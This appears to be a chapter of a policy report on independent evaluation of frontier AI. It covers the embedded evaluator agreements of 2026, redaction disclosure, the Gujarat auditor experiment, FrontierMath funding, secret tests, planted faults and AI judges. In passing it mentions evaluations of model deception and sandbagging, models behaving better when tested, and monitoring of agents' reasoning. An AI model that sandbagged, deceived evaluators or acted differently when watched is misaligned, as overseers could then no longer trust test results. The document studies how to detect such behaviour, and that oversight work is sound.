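### The agreements of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow. The table compares an earlier pilot at OpenAI with the agreements that followed the pledges.

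| Evaluator and company | People | Duration | Systems and records | Contact with staff | What the company may cut | Right to disclose cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | One from each group | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Sensitive information | No |
| METR at Anthropic (announced 15 October) | Six | Not reported | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams, with some exceptions | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, and METR may dispute cuts publicly |
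| Apollo Research at OpenAI (16 November) | Six | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, and Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI (16 November) | Not reported | Six weeks | Internal alignment evaluations, approved models and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Confidential information | Not reported |
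| METR at OpenAI (16 November) | Not reported | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | Not reported | Confidential information | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (16 November) | Not reported | Not reported | Model internals during training | Not reported | Confidential information | Not reported |

The pilot had the tightest restrictions on publication. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The public got a broad summary of their 61-page report, which OpenAI received in full. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

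OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. A company's report of a fix is a new claim, and an evaluator whose access has ended can't check it. A contract could restore the evaluator's access for a few days after the company reports its fixes.

METR has much broader access at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's six people have company hardware and office space but can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish them without prior approval.

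The exception for architecture matters because a model's architecture partly determines whether it reasons in words that a monitor can read. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may have to take the company's word on that point. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it, though the decision remains Anthropic's.

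Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. A relying party who reads that an "embedded evaluator" assessed Claude should therefore ask which tier the evaluator was in.

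OpenAI divided its November agreements by subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers the same four subjects as its list of claims about subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI gives Apollo access only for agreed claims, models and periods, and can withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it would look bad.

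Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concerns how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, so it is more a check on the company's tests than on a model. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

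METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. In November there was only preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2, because it covers incidents and practices across the company. Apollo may see some things in greater depth, but only for selected models and claims. Neither arrangement lets the evaluator rule out deception.

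### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes several people who think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

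Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to make, and considers the four organisations credible. But he notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

OpenAI replied that no standard exists for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs and describes the agreements as a first phase.

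OpenAI could have matched the access that Anthropic had given METR a month earlier, so the lack of a standard doesn't answer the criticism. OpenAI does have a reasonable argument for limiting access to what an evaluation needs. Someone judging whether a test measures deception doesn't need the company's customer data or its plans for new chips. The argument is weaker for claims that something never happened inside the company, because nobody can say in advance which message or log would contradict them.

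The terms may also change during the work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly leaving Apollo unable to reach a conclusion. It's unclear whether this was a new restriction or the one Apollo described in November.

Companies have reason to be careful, because an evaluator that works for several developers could reveal one company's methods to another, deliberately or in casual conversation. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. But the same details can matter for judging a model's risks, so a company can't always protect its secrets without also withholding evidence.

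Evaluators can reduce the danger of leaks. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a closed group inside METR may see. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may have too few resources and that companies may ignore their findings when making decisions, which secrecy rules don't address. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, similarly said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

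### What a hidden redaction does to a clean report

A company may have good reasons to remove a passage from an evaluator's report. But if the evaluator can't disclose that something was removed, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the company cut the passage describing them.

Suppose honest, skilled evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20. In 15 of those 20 cases, the company removes the problem from the published report. The public then sees 95 clean reports, but in 15 of these cases, or about 16 percent, the evaluators had found a serious problem. A reader who knew these rates would have put the chance of a problem at 20 percent before reading a report, so a clean one barely changes the estimate. If companies removed all 20 findings, every report would look clean and the public would learn nothing from reading one.

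Now suppose evaluators can state that the company made cuts, and that companies also make harmless cuts to eight of the 80 reports with no problem to hide. The other 72 are clean and uncut, so readers can rely on them. Readers also know to doubt the 23 reports that look clean but have cuts, of which 15, or about 65 percent, hide a problem.

A company can defeat this by making harmless cuts in every report. All 95 clean-looking reports would then have cuts, and the share with a hidden problem would be 16 percent again. An evaluator therefore also needs the right to say whether the missing material matters. METR has something close to this right at Anthropic, where it can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI may remove evidence, but Apollo can still explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

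METR had already made such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR disclosed that it had earlier seen five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see.

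Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what is important. To help with this, the evaluator could publish a hash of the complete report before the company makes any cuts. A regulator or court that later obtains the complete report could then confirm that nobody had altered it. Brundage and colleagues already recommend giving unredacted reports to company boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

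Contracts can also prevent a finding from reaching the draft. If OpenAI refuses to give Apollo a set of logs, Apollo cannot write findings that depend on them, so there is nothing to redact. Apollo can still disclose the refusal under its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its two planned reports will list the questions it could not assess.

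### Employees as witnesses

Before Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees, it has to establish the fact independently or obtain a formal statement from OpenAI attesting to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misunderstand another team's work. It also means that Apollo can publish employees' testimony against the company only if the company confirms it or Apollo has other evidence.

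OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would probably go elsewhere or say nothing.

Who chooses the interviewees can greatly affect what an evaluator learns. Suppose 50 engineers work on a company's monitoring and five of them know about a serious gap. An evaluator who interviews ten engineers at random has about a 69 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the ten, the chance could be zero. Even with random selection, the evaluator has only about a 42 percent chance of hearing about the gap if each of the five is only 50 percent likely to mention it when interviewed, perhaps because they fear for their jobs.

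Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. Korbak believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied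 that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. It denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising safety concerns. It did not publish the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

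Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. The three may have shared something no company would tolerate, or OpenAI may have used a vague rule against people it found inconvenient. Balesni and Korbak both worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower than METR had wanted.

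Whoever is right, an employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job, and doesn't know exactly why, may decide that it is safest to give evaluators short answers. The three researchers asked OpenAI in an open letter to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules a key early test. OpenAI said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In its October proposal, METR went further on one point and asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, so that an engineer could describe a gap in the monitoring without a manager present.

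## Checking the evaluator

An evaluator that received every record it asked for can still publish a false result. It might grade with bias because it hopes for another contract or a job with the developer. It might lack the skill to find an attack that a criminal would find quickly, or work carefully but use prompts that measure the wrong thing. It might also leak the developer's secrets, which would harm the developer but not the hospital board. The board sees only the final report, and a biased or incompetent report can look the same as a good one.

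### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on biased evaluators comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

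But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had apparently skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of almost equal size. One group kept the old system. The other had a new one in 2009 and 2010:

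1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

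Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The table gives the share of pollution readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

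The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old system, 73 percent of auditors' readings for boiler dust fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Some plants were much cleaner than the auditors reported, presumably because inventing an acceptable figure was cheaper than taking a measurement.

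An auditor's honesty seems to have depended considerably on who paid them and who checked their work, so the new system did more than attract more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the old one. This within-firm evidence is less certain when the comparison also uses back-checks.

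Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity unless its pollution was far above the limit, so an accurate report posed a serious risk only to those plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also accounted for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

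The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but no randomly chosen group went without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay and keep inventing numbers. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would keep hiring lenient auditors. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

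They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the revised scheme cites it.

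### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors, but far fewer competitors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in safety tests of the most capable AI together had only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

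These organisations also have different specialities. SecureBio assesses biological risks, for example, and Apollo concentrates on deception. If only three evaluators can competently run a certain test, a lottery still gives the developer its favourite a third of the time, and all three know they will deal with the same developer again soon. Drawing lots among all evaluators would reduce this problem, but might assign a hacking test to an organisation that specialises in biology.

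Duflo and colleagues note that auditors with few competitors may have more to lose from a bad reputation, though they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning an auditor for several years if it takes a long time to learn a client's business. That would probably suit AI developers, whose internal systems can take weeks to understand. It would also expose a developer's secrets to fewer outsiders than frequent rotation would.

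Back-checks should be easier for AI in one respect, because a model's 300 answers stay on file, whereas the smoke an auditor measured has gone by the time a second team arrives. Another grader can assess the same answers if the parties agree to share them. But regrading wouldn't reveal that the prompts were too mild, so another evaluator would sometimes need to write its own prompts.

Paying for accuracy would be harder in AI evaluation. Gujarat's limit for boiler dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and both teams measured it the same way. But two competent people can disagree about whether an AI system's answer gives "usable help" to an attacker. If an evaluator's bonus depended on matching a second person's grade, the evaluator would have a reason to guess that person's opinion.

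A regulator also backed the experiment. In the year before it began, about 10 percent of the plants that later filed audits had lost their utility supply at least once. Even so, roughly 30 percent of eligible plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were more likely to skip the audit under the old system. AI developers mostly take part in outside tests voluntarily, so a developer that disliked the result of a lottery could cancel the test.

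### FrontierMath

An evaluator's dependence on a company can affect the test itself as well as the grading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2 percent. The previous best was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

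Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems and had access to them and nearly all their solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed OpenAI's funding without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them.

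More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the FrontierMath problems, and many didn't know about OpenAI's role. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems, so most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its agreement with OpenAI had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and promised to disclose any future arrangements of this kind from the start.

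A reader who saw o3's score in December 2024 couldn't have known that OpenAI, which reported it, owned the test and had most of the answers. These facts don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The contract allowed Epoch AI to test any company's model and publish the results, which protected it from some kinds of pressure. But Epoch AI couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI could have prevented an outside review of the test.

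Epoch AI's safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. *bruce's shortform* points out that this set did not yet exist when an Epoch AI employee first described it as a safeguard. Even with the set in place, the check would be fairly weak. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, luck could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the 50 problems and on the other 250, so a smaller unfair advantage would probably go unnoticed. OpenAI would also receive the wording of the 50 problems and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

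bruce also relayed a comment that only some of the problems were at the frontier of mathematics, while others were about as hard as those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A model could therefore get a respectable score on FrontierMath without being able to do research mathematics. Finding this kind of flaw requires someone who can read the problems and has no reason to defend them.

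### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators get most of their funding from philanthropy and from the companies they assess. They compare the danger of taking company money to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

There is still a reasonable case for letting the audited company pay. The company creates the risk and profits from the product, so charging it seems fairer than charging taxpayers. The arrangement needs no new law, and the funding grows with the number of systems that need testing. Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, so without company money FrontierMath might have been smaller or might not have existed. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system, but that premium didn't keep most reports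 honest.

The alternatives have problems of their own:

| Who pays | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | The evaluator can afford to lose a company's goodwill | It may fear disappointing the donor, and it still needs the company's access |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care little about harm beyond what the policy covers |
| A pool run by a regulator | The company can't reward a lenient evaluator | The regulator may be slow, short of expertise or under political pressure |
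| Business customers | They want to know whether the product works | Each hopes that another customer will pay |
| A levy on all developers | No single company controls the money | The industry may control the body that spends it |

Insurers have a financial interest in accurate results, but only up to the limits of their policies. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, an attack that causes $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion. An insurer might therefore pay for good tests of common failures and neglect the rare disasters that worry governments most.

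A levy could raise a lot of money without costing developers much. If their combined revenues were $100 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million a year. The UK AI Security Institute's annual funding was £66 million, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend no particular funding model, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies. But they do want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and staff to wait before moving between evaluators and developers.

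In my hospital example, a central pool would stop the developer from withholding the fee after a bad result. The evaluator would still need access to the next model, so the body that runs the pool should also be able to require that access.

### Secret tests and the people who inspect them

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator can write a bad test. Keeping the test secret hides its flaws from the developer and the hospital board, especially if the test runs in protected hardware.

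Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They worry that one state might use a secret test to spy on another state's model, as in the camouflage pattern example, so someone has to check the test. But if the checking program is also secret, someone has to check that program, and so on without end. The board has the same problem with a weak test. It can ask an expert to inspect the prompts, but then it needs a reason to trust the expert.

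Harack and colleagues offer no complete solution, but they suggest several ways of making a dishonest test riskier:

- **Neutral reviewers.** People from states or institutions with no stake in the result inspect the secret material.
- **Public checking programs.** Anyone can read the program that examines the prompts. A dishonest evaluator can design prompts to get past it, but this takes effort.
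- **Several private checks.** Different parties write their own and compare the results. If the results differ, they investigate further.
- **Swapped material.** The evaluator states precisely what its test contains, and someone replaces part of it with openly developed material of the same kind. A large change in the result suggests that the statement was false.
- **Surprise checks.** The evaluator commits to its test before it sees the checks. If the test isn't what the evaluator said it was, the evaluator must either risk detection or refuse a check that is obviously harmless.

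The board could use swapped material without seeing any secret prompts. Suppose the model gives no dangerous answers to the evaluator's 150 secret prompts, but gives 12 dangerous answers to a set of 150 openly written prompts that is supposed to be equally difficult. If the two sets really were equally difficult, all 12 would fall among the open prompts only about 0.02 percent of the time. The secret prompts are probably too mild, although the open ones might also be harder than intended.

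A surprise check is useful only once, because the next evaluator can prepare for it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that an agreement could allow past tests to be examined with any check invented later. An evaluator who submitted a dishonest test would then have to worry for years about being caught.

Publishing the prompts later has a similar effect. The evaluator publishes a hash of them before the test and the prompts themselves when it stops using them, perhaps two years afterwards. Critics can then judge the test, but a hospital might rely on a bad result in the meantime. Harack and colleagues describe a related arrangement for treaties in which the delay starts long and gets shorter as the parties gain confidence. They warn that a lie could go undetected for a long time unless the parties also open a sample of the material early, chosen at random or by an opponent. Prompts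 that contain instructions for making weapons could never be published safely, so they would always need a reviewer.

### Planting known faults

Besides reviewing whether an evaluator's tests look sensible, someone can give it systems with known problems to measure how often it misses real ones. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for checking any kind of inspector this way. The employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution already varied enough for back-checks to expose invented readings.

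Suppose a regulator gives an evaluator 20 versions of a model, 12 of which have a planted fault, such as helping with attacks on hospitals when the request is disguised as fiction. The evaluator doesn't know how many are faulty. It reports a fault in nine of the 12 and in one of the other eight.

The evaluator's estimated miss rate is 3/12, or 25 percent, and its false-alarm rate is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. The sound versions are necessary because without them, an evaluator that called every model faulty would get a perfect score.

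The board can use these figures to interpret a clean report. If one in five models of this type has such a fault, then of 1,000 models, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound. The evaluator gives clean reports to 50 of the faulty models (25 percent) and 700 of the sound ones (87.5 percent). Of the 750 models with clean reports, 50 are faulty, so a clean report reduces the probability of a fault from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

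Twelve faults are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 57 percent. If the miss rate were 57 percent, a model with a clean report would still have about a 14 percent chance of being faulty. Even an evaluator that found all 12 faults could have a miss rate of up to 22 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below 5 percent, an evaluator would have to find 59 out of 59 faults.

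In the sandbagging game described earlier, the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that pace, examining 59 models would take one person more than a year and a half. Regulators could instead pool the results of many small trials, as long as the evaluator's staff and methods stay roughly the same.

The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. If they are easier to find, the evaluator will look better than it is, so the developer shouldn't choose the faults. An evaluator that recognises a planted model may work unusually hard on it, just as a model may behave unusually well in a test. The regulator can reduce this risk by sending planted models through the same channels as ordinary work, at unpredictable times.

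To help detect leaks, the developer can give each evaluator a slightly different version of a harmless technical detail. If one version appears at a competitor, the evaluator who received it is the likely source. This won't catch someone who passes on a general idea in conversation.

### AI models as evaluators

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade answers and search records. A model that grades 10,000 answers can make the same mistake in all of them. *Labelling Data with Unknown References* (de Wynter, 2025) collects criticisms of such AI judges from other research. The judges' verdicts can disagree with those of people and change with the wording of the instructions. A judge may have memorised the test material, and the reasons it gives for a verdict may be spurious.

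Language models also tend to rate their own writing above other text that people consider equally good. Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of the dangerous answers from unrelated models but 30 percent of those from models in its own family. If an unrelated model and a related one each give 20 dangerous answers, the judge will report about 18 for the unrelated model and 14 for the related one, so the related model will look safer even though it isn't. Using a judge from another company helps, but models from different companies may have learned from similar text and may miss some of the same problems.

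People can regrade a random sample, including answers the judge called safe. They can also mix in answers they already know are dangerous and measure the judge's miss rate as they would a human evaluator's. They should do this separately for each family of models.

Investigations are harder to check this way. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators relied on AI agents with worse judgment than human researchers, and readers don't know what the agents overlooked. An investigator with more time could add a few invented incidents to a copy of the logs and count how many the agents find. If the agents run on a model from the company under investigation, the investigator should also repeat part of the search with another company's model.

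### Testing a grader without an answer key

Planted faults can test an evaluator only if someone knows the right answer. For some tasks nobody does, or finding out would cost too much. De Wynter's No-Data Algorithm is an attempt to test an evaluator in these cases. It uses ideas from the interactive proofs behind the game with the red and green balls.

The method assumes that the correct label depends on a list of yes-or-no criteria and a rule for combining them. For example, an answer might count as dangerous if it meets at least two of three criteria: it gives working instructions, it applies to equipment that hospitals use, and a beginner could follow it. The evaluator and the verifier both know the criteria. The evaluator also claims to know the combining rule, which the verifier doesn't need to know.

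For each item, the two sides do the following:

1. The evaluator proposes a label and produces a different item that it considers similar in the relevant ways.
2. The verifier chooses one of two checks at random. In one, it checks whether the two items give the same results on the list of criteria. In the other, it splits any compound criteria into their parts and checks whether the pieces of the first item have counterparts in the second.
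3. They repeat this for an agreed number of rounds. If the evaluator fails once, it fails for that item.

de Wynter argues that an evaluator that doesn't know how to label the items gets through *r* rounds with a probability of (1/4)^*r*, or about 1.6 percent for three rounds. This seems optimistic. An evaluator that could prepare for one check but not the other would pass whenever the verifier happened to choose the right one. That would happen half the time, so it would get through three rounds with a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

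The algorithm can also correct labels. When the evaluator fails, the verifier switches its label to the opposite one with a chosen probability *ϕ*. If the evaluator's own accuracy is *α*, de Wynter's upper limit for the expected accuracy afterwards is

1 − (1 − *α*)(1 − *ϕ* + *ϕ*(1/4)^*r*).

With an accuracy of 54 percent, three rounds and *ϕ* = 1, this comes to more than 99 percent. But the formula assumes the evaluator bluffs on exactly the items it labels wrongly. An evaluator that guesses will sometimes guess right, and switching those labels makes them wrong. De Wynter therefore recommends focusing more on how often the evaluator passes the checks.

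De Wynter tested the method on artificial strings of ones and zeros, with criteria such as whether a string contained an even number of ones. A small trained classifier and OpenAI's o3-mini served as evaluators. They passed 100 percent of the checks on the kind of strings they had learned about, and about 5 percent on strings with different criteria. Their labels for the unfamiliar strings were about 54 percent accurate, so the checks correctly showed that they didn't know the task. o3-mini did much worse when it had to write a similar string, so he let it choose one from the data.

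The method has a serious gap if the evaluator is dishonest, because neither check uses the label. An evaluator that understands the criteria could produce a perfect match every time and still call every dangerous answer safe. The checks help find incompetent graders by testing whether the evaluator understands the grading guide, but they don't establish that it grades honestly.

The verifier must also be able to apply the criteria itself. A computer can easily count the 1s in a string, but deciding whether a beginner could follow an attack plan takes much of the expertise that the evaluator was supposed to provide. Some labels may not come from a fixed list of criteria. The method is therefore more promising for narrow tasks with precise rules than for grading the hospital test.

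### Accreditation and audit laws

A hospital board can't test every evaluator it might rely on, so it would help if a specialised body did. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American nonprofit that oversees the auditors of public companies. The body could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want accreditation to have several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in biological risks wouldn't automatically qualify to assess computer security. Independent researchers would study the quality of audits and publish their findings.

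Eight evaluators, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to work on shared standards. They understand evaluation better than most officials do, but a body of evaluators may hesitate to expel a member. This is a good reason for the government to have the final say on standards.

State legislators in California (AB 1405) and Illinois (SB 315) have also taken up the subject. AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps a relying party find out who an auditor is, but it gives little assurance about the auditor's work unless someone also checks that work, since Gujarat's auditors were all certified while they were inventing readings.

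Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that the shortage of evaluators may limit how much this achieves. Requiring more audits could also encourage evaluators to produce cheap, superficial ones. An accrediting body could guard against this by phasing in audit requirements and by testing every accredited evaluator with a few planted faults each year.

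## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

Suppose a competent evaluator has tested the committed model with fresh prompts and reported 300 clean answers. The hospital board then has good evidence about the system that answered on the day of the test. But the developer may serve a different system to the hospital's staff next month.

### How the two come apart

A company can submit one version of a model for testing and release another. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for its Maverick model. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version that anyone could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests, and according to The Decoder (2025) the experimental version had written longer, more heavily formatted answers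 with many emoticons. AiNews reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once LMArena had scored it.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena also changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena's rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta may therefore have made no false statement, but a reader who overlooked that word would have credited the public model with another model's score.

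Developers also change models between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tamper-proof version records, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. But even a small change can have a large effect on behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

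A provider can also save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. The provider may be a reseller rather than the model's developer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) from three of the services. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own API and about 37 percent through the resellers.

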